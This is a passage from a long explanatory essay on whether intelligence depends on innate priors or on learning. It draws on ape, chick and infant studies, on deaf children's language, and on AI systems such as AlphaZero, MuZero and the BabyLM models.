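His proposal explains several of the instincts well. The mouse's reaction to a looming shape depends on a structure in the brainstem, so it can work while the cortex is still useless. The brainstem could also turn a newborn's eyes towards anything roughly like a face, and the cortex would then learn about faces because the baby sees so many. Cats that lose their cortex in infancy can still walk, groom themselves and find food, as we would expect if their instincts are outside the cortex.

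The rats' place cells are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's proposal, because the hippocampus is on the learning side of his division but produces a map on the first outing. Byrnes can reply that the hippocampus learns very fast, or that it has already practised on the brain's own spontaneous activity, which helps to organise the visual system before an animal opens its eyes. These replies are plausible, but they make the proposal hard to refute, because one can always say that a region that works early also learned early.

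It is also unclear where a region's settings end and its knowledge begins. The design of a convolutional network, for example, is also knowledge about pictures. Chollet had the same difficulty deciding which priors to count. Nor does a large network's small genome show that the network has to learn from scratch. The digit network was large and had a small genome, yet it recognised 94 percent of digits before any training.

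If Byrnes is right, engineers may need to copy only the learning procedure to get most of human ability, since the drives take up little of the brain. But they would still have to supply some drives, since people learn about one another partly because they care what others think.

### Whether AI needs this explanation

Zador expects engineers to need the brain's design principles. He thinks that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine built much like a brain will have all of them. Defenders of other approaches often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Zador replies that an aeroplane flies faster and farther than a bird but can't dive into water to catch a fish.

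AI progress since 2019 counts against part of this argument. Zador wrote that year that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models now do much of this well, and their developers didn't need to know how a child's brain does it. AI researchers did borrow from neuroscience earlier. Convolutional networks go back to studies of the visual cortex, and reinforcement learning to studies of animals. But these ideas were rough, and engineers could use them without being able to explain how a brain works.

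Language models also get help that a child's brain doesn't. They learn from text written by people who had already divided the world into objects, causes and intentions, so the data contains some of what human priors produce.

A better prior should matter most where such data are scarce. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, estimates that evolution has optimised hundreds of millions of choices in the brain's design, and argues that AI systems' designs are crude by comparison. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still being prepared for motorways and snow. The post accepts that developers can make up for a crude design with far more data and computing power than any child has.

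Engineers could find a better prior without neuroscience by trying out designs and keeping the ones that learn well, as Turing proposed to do with his child machines. Evolution also produced the human brain by trial and error, although that took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals.

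## Experiments on what children and animals can learn

Psychologists can study a learner's prior without understanding its brain. When two different learners have the same experience but develop different abilities, the difference comes from what they brought to it. Researchers can also compare similar learners with different experience to find out which parts of that experience matter. Because they may not deprive human babies of ordinary experience, the evidence comes from apes, newly hatched chicks, children who missed out on such experience, and short sessions with babies and adults.

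### Apes in human homes

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her with their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they dressed, fed and tested the two in the same way. Gua learned faster at first, including how to obey simple requests. By the end each responded to about a hundred spoken phrases, with Donald slightly ahead, but Gua had not said a word, and Donald had begun to copy her barks for food.

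Chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, so one that can't talk might still be able to learn a language. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, arranged for people to raise an infant chimpanzee, Nim, and teach him signs. Nim learned about 125 signs in under four years, and his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of them. Many looked like simple sentences, but after studying the videotapes Terrace changed his mind and argued in 1979 that they weren't. A child's sentences get longer as the child learns more words, but Nim's combinations stayed at an average of about one and a half signs. His longest combination had sixteen signs, but it was a request for an orange that repeated the same few. Roughly 40 percent of his signing copied what a teacher had just signed. Children copy less than that, and they do it less as they grow.

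Nim's upbringing was very different from a child's, though, because he had about sixty teachers, few of them fluent signers. The bonobo Kanzi did better than Nim. He picked up picture symbols as an infant, while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. At eight, he carried out 72 percent of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. His own messages remained short and were mostly requests.

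The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022) that these projects show chimpanzees lack the right learning mechanisms, since raising one among humans doesn't produce a human mind. He adds that brain size can't be the whole explanation, because children have smaller brains than adults and learn languages better. That comparison is weak, because a two-year-old's brain is already about four fifths of its adult size and more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's. The ape projects show that a human upbringing is not enough, but they don't show whether apes lack general learning capacity, a prior for language, or a strong enough interest in what people are trying to tell them.

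### One set of tests for apes and toddlers

A wider range of tests can help distinguish between these explanations. If humans have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better at everything. If humans have instead evolved a special talent for learning from one another, children too young for school should do better only at dealing with other people. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

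The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward while its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution that a person had just demonstrated, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
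|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding what others see and want | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that human children start with a special set of social skills, which they then use to learn the rest of their culture's knowledge.

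The averages exaggerate the contrast. The tie on causes and tools depends heavily on the stick task, a single trial in which chimpanzees succeeded 74 percent of the time and children 23 percent. On the other three tasks in that group, children averaged about 80 percent and chimpanzees about 63. Herrmann and colleagues accept that what distinguishes humans may therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The social gap also depends heavily on the demonstrations, which made up only three trials. Without them, it would shrink from 38 points to 20. Participants could also succeed by guessing in 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing makes real differences in skill look smaller.

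Results from other species raise doubts about what the tests measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes, although their brains are much smaller. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for a bird. Either a large brain adds little to these skills, or the tasks are too coarse to detect what it adds.

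The chimpanzees and children took the same tests but had different upbringings. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and lived in African sanctuaries, while the children had spent about a year talking with their families. Most of the tasks therefore compare abilities the participants had already acquired. The tasks with demonstrations come closest to testing learning itself, and the species differed most on those tasks. A child who can copy a solution after seeing it once can learn from the experience of everyone around her, while an ape has to find out much more for itself.

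### Chicks that have seen one object

Researchers can control a chick's experience much more strictly. Chicks can walk within hours of hatching, and they imprint, treating the first conspicuous moving thing they see as their mother and trying to stay near it. Marcus counts imprinting as "innately-guided learning", because the chick inherits a readiness to learn one particular thing. Imprinting also gives researchers a simple test of recognition, since a chick that goes to its "mother" rather than to something else has recognised her.

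The psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues hatch chicks in darkness and move each one to a chamber that contains no solid objects. The food is loose grain, which forms heaps with no fixed shape. The only objects the chick sees are shown on screens on two walls. In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (Wood, 2013), the chicks first saw a single virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood showed 35 chicks this object from eleven new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks usually went to the familiar object, even when the image of the unfamiliar one was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* describes a more restricted version, in which ten chicks saw only three images of an object and many could still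 recognise it from other angles.

But a single object can provide a lot of experience, because a chick sees it from many distances and positions as it walks around and moves its head. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* to argue against the idea that a newborn's data must be poor. They have also trained neural networks on simulations of the chicks' views.

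The experience also has to be the right kind. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* (Wood and Wood, 2024) describes an experiment in which 11 chicks grew up with a realistic object and 12 with a line drawing of one. All 11 chicks in the first group learned to recognise their object from new angles. The second group performed at chance overall after more than 100 hours of watching, although four of the chicks did somewhat better than chance. Human adults recognise a line drawing of a cup at once, but they have already seen many real cups.

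Earlier experiments by the same laboratory suggested that chicks also need objects to move slowly and smoothly to learn to recognize them. The laboratory had also reported that chicks prefer slowly turning objects, but Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to repeat this and found either no preference or a preference for fast ones. This doesn't refute the claim about recognition, because what chicks like to look at may differ from what they need to learn. But it shows why other laboratories should repeat the recognition experiments too.

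Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested newborn chicks for object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, they raised eight chicks with an object that was never hidden. When the object first moved behind one of two screens, all eight chicks spent more of the next minute near that screen than near the other.

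They then raised four chicks in a world where objects teleport. Whenever the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other. This rule is as regular as the normal one, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. In the tests, all four still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

A learner with no expectations about objects would have learned either rule equally well. The chicks' prior is an example of the trade-off that the no-free-lunch theorem describes. Because of it, they don't have to learn that objects persist, but it also stopped them from learning a simple fact about the world they lived in.

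The experiment has two main weaknesses. It used very few chicks, although each completed many trials. A simpler explanation is also possible, that a chick just runs to where it last saw its mother and expects nothing. Some trials in the first experiment made this less likely. A screen slid in front of the object and carried it off to one side, and seven of the eight chicks still preferred the correct screen. The chicks from the teleporting world did not take that test.

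The prior may come from experience before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross an embryo's retina long before it can see. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. The embryo's brain also strengthens connections between neurons that fire in close succession, and simulated networks with both features develop useful visual priors. Wood and colleagues suggest that the chick's brain learns about objects in this way and that part of it then stops changing, which would explain why the teleporting object had no effect. Their experiments didn't test this. If they are right, the chick learns its prior before it hatches, from activity its own body produces.

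### What babies look at

Researchers can't raise babies in such chambers, so they measure how long babies look at surprising events. The baby sits on a parent's lap in front of a small stage or a screen. A camera, or an observer who can't see the display, records each look, which ends when the baby turns away for about two seconds. In many studies, researchers repeat the same event until the baby gets bored and looks only half as long as at the start. Then they show two new events, one ordinary and one impossible. If babies look longer at the impossible one, the researchers infer that it violated an expectation.

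In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and over like a drawbridge, then put a box in its path. Babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped against it. In 1992, Karen Wynn put one doll on a stage, hid it behind a screen and added a second doll while the babies watched. Five-month-olds looked longer if the screen then dropped to reveal only one doll. In Amanda Woodward's experiments, babies watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, babies looked longer if the hand reached for the other toy than if it took a new path to the same toy, as though they had expected the person to want the same thing.

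Spelke and others conclude that babies have core knowledge, a small set of inborn systems for thinking about objects, number, agents and a few other subjects. But longer looking has many possible causes. In Wynn's experiment, when a second doll was added to the first, the impossible result was one doll, which is also what the babies had seen at the start. In her subtraction version, one of two dolls was taken away, and the impossible result was two dolls, again the same as at the start. Babies who prefer looking at familiar things would therefore look longer at the impossible results, as would babies who can add and subtract.

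A five-month-old has also been awake for well over a thousand hours, so even a perfect looking-time experiment at that age couldn't show that the expectation was present from birth. This is why the chick experiments matter so much to the argument.

Most of the classic experiments tested only a few dozen babies, so laboratories formed a project called ManyBabies to repeat some of them on a large scale. Its first study, published in 2020, tested more than 2,300 babies in 67 laboratories. It confirmed that babies listen longer to the sing-song speech adults use with them than to ordinary speech, but the effect was about half as large as earlier studies had suggested. Looking time can therefore detect a real preference, although small studies tend to exaggerate its strength.

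Another classic finding fared worse. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden figure struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the babies could then reach for either character. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper, which suggested that people begin to judge others' behaviour before they can talk. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment, only about half of the babies chose the helper, as they would if choosing at random. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, which reports the replication, concludes that the preference is weaker or develops later than previously thought, or doesn't exist.

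The evidence for core knowledge is strongest for objects, where different methods give consistent results and newborn animals show similar abilities. It is weaker for arithmetic, and the idea of an inborn preference for helpful characters has lost much of its support.

### Children without a language

The best-known child to grow up without language is Genie, whom social workers in Los Angeles found in 1970 at the age of 13. Her father had kept her shut in a room, and hardly anyone had spoken to her. She later learned many words and could put them together, but never mastered ordinary English grammar. Some psychologists took this as proof that people can learn a first language only in childhood. But Genie had also gone hungry, been beaten and lived without company. She may have had a brain disorder from birth, and her care after the rescue was unstable. Any of these could have affected her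 language.

Deaf children provide better evidence. Most have hearing parents, and many used to reach school age, or even their teens, without learning any language, although their families loved and fed them. Elissa Newport found that adults who had started learning American Sign Language after the age of 12 made more grammatical mistakes than those who had signed from birth, even after decades of signing.

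Rachel Mayberry and colleagues then separated the effects of learning sign language late from those of learning any language late. They compared two groups who had begun to sign at similar ages, in late childhood or early adolescence. People who had been born deaf and had had little language before then did poorly on tests of grammar, while those who had learned to speak before losing their hearing did much better. An early language evidently helps people learn a later one, even if one is spoken and the other signed. The groups also differed in other ways, since the children who had once been able to hear had learned many other things from years of ordinary conversation. But age alone can't easily explain the result. An early language seems to become part of the prior that a person brings to learning the next one.

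Researchers in Nicaragua saw children add grammar to the poor input they received. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived apart from one another and communicated with their families through homemade gestures. Then new schools in Managua, the capital, brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers tried to teach them to lip-read Spanish, with little success, but the children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the school buses. Younger children who arrived later turned these shared gestures into a language with a richer grammar than the older children used.

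Ann Senghas and colleagues documented one such change in 2004. They showed people a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street, and asked them to describe it. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured as they spoke made a single movement that combined the rolling with the descent, and the first deaf pupils often did the same. Later pupils usually made one sign for "roll" and another for "descend". Separate signs let a signer combine either one with other signs, much as an English speaker can say "roll up" or "walk down". The first pupils had provided few examples of separate signs, so the later pupils must have contributed something themselves.

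A nativist would say that children contribute an inborn expectation of how languages work. Another possible explanation is that any learner with a limited memory tends to break up a message into reusable parts. Simon Kirby and colleagues found support for this in a 2008 laboratory experiment with adults. They taught a volunteer random names for moving shapes, used that person's answers to train the next volunteer, and so on down a chain of ten. Under some conditions the names developed regular parts for colour, shape and movement, although nobody intended this. The volunteers already spoke a language and may have brought the idea with them, so the experiment can't rule out the nativist account.

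On both accounts, the children have a prior that goes beyond their input. The children also needed each other. Deaf children who grow up alone with hearing parents invent gestures and often use them in a consistent order, but no single child is known to have invented a full language.

### What lies behind fast learning

Young children can learn a new rule from very little evidence. *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* (Smithsonian magazine, 2019) describes an experiment in which Alison Gopnik's laboratory showed toddlers a box that lit up and played music with two red blocks on top, but not with a green one and a yellow one. Eighteen-month-olds worked out that the two objects had to match, and chose a pair with the same shape to start the box. A toddler who learns this from one or two examples must already expect that machines follow rules and that sameness is worth noticing.

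In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such expectations help adults. They built a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. Players got no instructions. They also made versions with altered graphics, each hiding one kind of familiar cue while keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

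| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same, except that no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
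| Decoy blocks everywhere, so that objects don't stand out | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In this table, the version where no two platforms or ladders look alike builds on the version with disguised empty space, not the version with misleading pictures. Specific knowledge, such as what a key is for, mattered less than the general expectation that things that stand out are worth investigating. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 players did. With all the visual cues hidden, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

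The slowdown might have come from the confusing graphics rather than the loss of useful knowledge. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding objects, their meanings or the free space made no significant difference to the program. It needed almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network had a built-in prior for visual similarity. This control makes it much more convincing that losing useful knowledge slowed people down, but it can't rule out other human difficulties, such as limited memory. Players of the hardest version reported that they could finish only by memorising it, which would slow them down even if they had lost no useful knowledge.

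Comparing learning speeds can be misleading. In the original version of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, so people seemed more than a thousand times as efficient. But at the players' rate of 3,000 presses a minute, 4 million would take about 22 hours. The program started with almost no knowledge, while a twenty-year-old player has been awake for more than 100,000 hours. Most of those hours had nothing to do with games, but they taught her about ladders, keys and falling. After the researchers replaced the graphics with meaningless textures, people needed 6,500 presses, which still made them about 600 times as efficient as the program. The remaining gap could come from priors that the new graphics left in place, such as familiarity with arrow keys and gravity, or from a better way of learning, but the experiment can't separate the two.

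Good priors can also hurt performance. In a game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Priors that a machine could learn

These experiments make it very unlikely that people could learn as they do without a suitable prior. A machine will also need one to match their sample efficiency, but an engineer doesn't have to write it by hand. People have to learn that keys open doors, and this knowledge then works as a prior when they start a new game. The signers who had once spoken brought a prior from their first language to their second, and even the chick's belief that objects persist may come from training inside the egg. Dubey and colleagues suggest giving machines better priors either by building them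 in or by letting the machines condense earlier experience into reusable knowledge.

A learner can't acquire all of its priors through learning. Marcus points out that at least one learning mechanism has to be innate, because without one a learner couldn't learn anything. For a machine, the equivalent is a network design and an update rule that somebody has chosen. How much more the machine needs at the start depends on what its experience can supply, and it may need a different starting point from a child's. Most of the chicks that watched line drawings failed because their data lacked something they needed, even though they had over a hundred hours of it and a prior that was good enough for real objects.

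Much of what children need comes from other people. They copy demonstrations and learn language from people who already have one. In Managua, children built a language with their classmates. A machine can get some of this from recordings of what people have said and done. But children can also ask questions, try out answers and see how people react, which a machine can't do with recordings alone.

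## Training experiments that vary what a model starts with

Researchers can delete a component of a model or change its training data, train a new copy from scratch and see what it fails to learn. They can't do the same with a child, for example by removing the expectation that objects persist and raising the child again. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests what to vary by treating the abilities of any mind or machine as depending on four things: built-in algorithms, built-in formats for representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward, and would get the rest from experience.

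### Game programs without human games or rules

Researchers have come closest to a blank slate in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned to predict the moves in about 160,000 games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A person who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000, less than a fiftieth as many. Later that year, AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game.

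These programs improve by repeating four steps.

1. A neural network looks at the position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead through hundreds of possible continuations. This usually leads to a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program makes that move and plays on in the same way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.

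The search therefore generates training data as well as improving AlphaGo Zero's play. The program's Elo rating was 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. A 400-point lead on this scale means winning about ten games out of eleven.

DeepMind's researchers described the program as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. Marcus thinks this is overstated, and he lists what the programmers had built in. In 2019 DeepMind announced MuZero, which lacked some of these built-in elements.

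| Built-in component on Marcus's list | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Yes | Yes |
| Convolution, which applies the same filter everywhere on the board | Yes | Yes |
| The rules of the game | Yes, the search used them to work out what follows each move | Not in the search, but the game still provides the legal moves in the current position and the final result |
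| The board as a grid of the right size | Yes | Yes for board games; for video games it gets the screen image |
| Use of the Go board's symmetry under rotation and reflection | AlphaGo Zero only | No |

MuZero has to learn to predict the effects of moves, which AlphaZero's search could look up using the rules of the game. One part of MuZero's network turns the current position into a list of numbers. Another takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any reward. A third uses the numbers to estimate which moves are promising and who will win. Training checks only whether the predicted moves, rewards and results were right, so the numbers don't have to describe the board. MuZero played chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero and Go slightly better. The same design also set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

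Marcus had expected that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either DeepMind's earlier Atari program or AlphaZero. He was right about the Atari program, which had neither rules nor tree search, but MuZero plays both kinds of game with less built in than AlphaZero.

MuZero's best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. In 2021 a redesigned variant called EfficientZero equalled or beat human testers on at least half of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. Marcus had also complained that DeepMind adjusted its machinery for each class of games. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their program, Dreamer, had learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It also learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. But it started from scratch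 on each task, and in Minecraft it earned rewards for reaching twelve milestones that people had chosen.

### English from a child's number of words

A program can't discover English by playing against itself, so language is a harder test. Chomsky argued that what children hear fits infinitely many grammars. Since nearly all children settle on the right one, he thought they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. This poverty-of-the-stimulus argument would no longer be persuasive if a model without such constraints learned English as well as a child does from the same number of words.

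Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, collect three estimates of how many words a child hears by the age of five. They range from 6 to 60 million. Developers of the leading commercial models keep the size of their training data secret, but the Chinese company Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words. For a child who has heard 50 million words, the ratio is

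27,000,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 540,000

The ratio would be 4.5 million with the lowest estimate for children and 450,000 with the highest. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times. The paper is about a 2023 competition, and the gap has grown since. But the ratio overstates how much data a model needs to learn a language, because Qwen3 covers 119 languages, computer programming and far more facts than any five-year-old knows.

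The BabyLM challenge, a competition Warstadt and colleagues describe, provides a fairer comparison. Since 2023 its organisers have invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or on 10 million in a smaller track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and a group's combined judgement scores 96 percent.

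In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report that GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, has the best scores, 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. A model with no built-in grammar can therefore learn most ordinary English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and ten times as many words add only five points. The comparison still favours the model somewhat, because it could train on the same text many times, while a child hears each sentence once. Only about 19 percent of GPT-BERT's text was transcribed speech, and the rest was written, much of it educational.

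Later rounds have not produced a breakthrough. From 2025 the organisers limited the total number of words a model could read in training, counting repeats, to ten times the word budget. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the baselines, which included GPT-BERT. Some of the small models came close to a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on the grammar test BLiMP but fell well short of it on tests of understanding. Models seem to need much less text to learn grammar than to acquire the knowledge and reasoning that the tests of understanding require.

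Making the training more like childhood hasn't helped much either. Many BabyLM entrants presented simple sentences before complicated ones, which brought no consistent improvement. Others added pictures or had a larger model respond to what the small one wrote. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the organisers' call for the 2026 round, reports that the models with pictures did not beat the baselines and that those with responses from a larger model did not beat the best text-only models. Blind children learn to speak, so pictures can't be essential.

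The 2026 round adds Dutch and Chinese. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. An automated research system developed their own entry, which ranked first. Ten leading entries scored between 67 and 73 percent on BLiMP, lower than GPT-BERT in 2024. This isn't necessarily a decline, because GPT-BERT could reread its training text without limit and the 2026 ranking combines nine measures. On a test of physical common sense, the same entries scored between 36 and 41 percent, while guessing would score 37.5 percent.

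BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, but Chomsky's argument concerns rare ones. To turn "The man who is tall can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, even though "is" comes first. Sentences that make this clear are at most about 0.2 percent of what children hear, yet children usually follow the rule by age five. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained models on a mixture of speech and simple writing that resembles what children hear and have read to them, then tested the models on this and three other constructions. The last column of the table shows the original GPT-2, which learned from 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 7 billion words. All figures are percentages, and guessing would produce 50.

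| Construction | Right and wrong example | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | "Can the man who is tall swim?" / "Is the man who tall can swim?" | 55 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| Limits on what a question can ask about | "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" / "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| "Himself" and "herself" | "The boy said the girl likes herself" / "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 53 | 62 | 73 | 78 |
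| "Wanna" | "When do you wanna laugh?" / "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 65 | 75 | 92 | 44 |

Three of the four constructions improved steadily with more words. The models also didn't depend on direct examples. When the researchers removed the sentences that directly showed the right rule, results did not get consistently worse, so the models were generalising from related sentences. This counts against the claim that nobody could learn such rules without inborn grammar. (GPT-2 did badly on "wanna" probably because the word is rare in writing.)

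Yes/no questions are the exception: models trained on 100 million words did no better than guessing. GPT-2 still did much worse than a five-year-old, despite training on more than a hundred times as many words as a child hears. The recent commercial model GPT-5.4 scored over 90 percent on every construction, so a model can learn the rule, but nobody has shown that one can learn it from only as many words as a child hears.

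Yang, Bisazza and colleagues then tried to help models learn by training one on nested brackets before English, biasing another toward the grammatical structure of sentences, and making a third give more weight to recent words at first. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but didn't consistently improve their handling of the four difficult constructions. Children evidently bring something to the task that researchers have not yet identified, though it need not be specific to language.

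Bazin and colleagues also think the models learn differently from children, partly because the type of text makes so little difference. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. This is suggestive at best, because small children also learn to talk in societies where adults say very little directly to them.

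### What one child and one chick saw

Children also have to connect words to things. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 percent of his waking time. The model learned to match still pictures from the video with transcribed words spoken at the same moment. Given a word and four pictures of the boy's surroundings, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to about 35 percent with clean photographs of objects it had not seen.

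Some nativists hold that children need inborn ideas about objects or other people's intentions to learn their first nouns. The model learned words such as "ball" without any such ideas built in. But people had already divided the speech into words, and the boy had helped select the pictures by turning his head towards whatever interested him. Matching a few dozen nouns to pictures is also a very small part of language.

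For a project called BabyView, Bria Long and colleagues collected hundreds of hours of this kind of video from many children. Their models improved with more video but remained worse than models trained on carefully selected pictures, especially at vision.

The laboratory that raised chicks with a single object also built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded about 80,000 images of what a chick would see as it moved around. In 2023 Lalit Pandey and colleagues used these images to train vision transformers, which are networks without convolution. Training encouraged the networks to form similar representations of images close together in time. They learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had.

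The researchers, however, used labelled images to train a simple classifier that read the network's output, and the chicks had no labels. The training method also relies on the assumption that whatever is in view now was probably in view a moment ago. This is much weaker than a built-in concept of an object, but it was enough for recognition. The experiment didn't test whether the network treats hidden objects as still existing.

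### Learning how to learn

Marcus's second list had ten things he thought AI would probably need from the start, including representations of objects, sets and places, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to weigh benefits against drawbacks. When a moderator asked Yann LeCun which of the ten had to be innate, he said none of them. Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, is the main reason to think that people don't have to write such priors by hand.

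1. Pick a task at random from a large family of practice tasks.
2. Copy the model and train the copy briefly on a few examples of that task.
3. Test the copy on other examples of the same task.
4. Adjust the original model's starting weights slightly, in the direction that would have improved the copy's test result.
5. Discard the copy and repeat with another task, thousands of times.

Suppose the baker practises on ovens that bake best at 190, 200 and 210 degrees, and each loaf halves the gap between her setting and the best one. Step 4 gradually moves her starting point to 200, the average. If her next oven bakes best at 204, one loaf brings her within two degrees of that. Starting at 230, she would have needed four loaves. Her experience with earlier ovens has become her prior for new ones. But if the next oven bakes best at 300, she is worse off than if she had started at 230, because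 the practice ovens were a poor guide to it.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used this method to give a network a preference for simple rules. They started with a Bayesian model, a program that gives every possible rule a probability in advance and revises it as examples arrive. This model gave simpler rules higher initial probabilities. They drew 25,000 miniature languages from it as practice tasks for the network. One such language might contain only the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Afterwards the network could learn new ones from a handful of examples. It also learned from real English text, which is too messy for most Bayesian models, and handled nested phrases better than an ordinary network.

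*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) replies that the network acquired a good starting point rather than a real prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the evidence throughout, so more training doesn't make it forget the prior. McCoy and Griffiths had trained their network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, the network began to memorise the examples and its predictions for other strings got worse.

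They also found that the original test was too easy, because it included only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In the language of matching a's and b's, a network trained on 1,000 examples, with at most 16 of each letter, correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 of each letter and failed on every longer string they tried. With 100,000 examples, the limit rose to 45. A Bayesian learner can find the actual rule, which works at any length.

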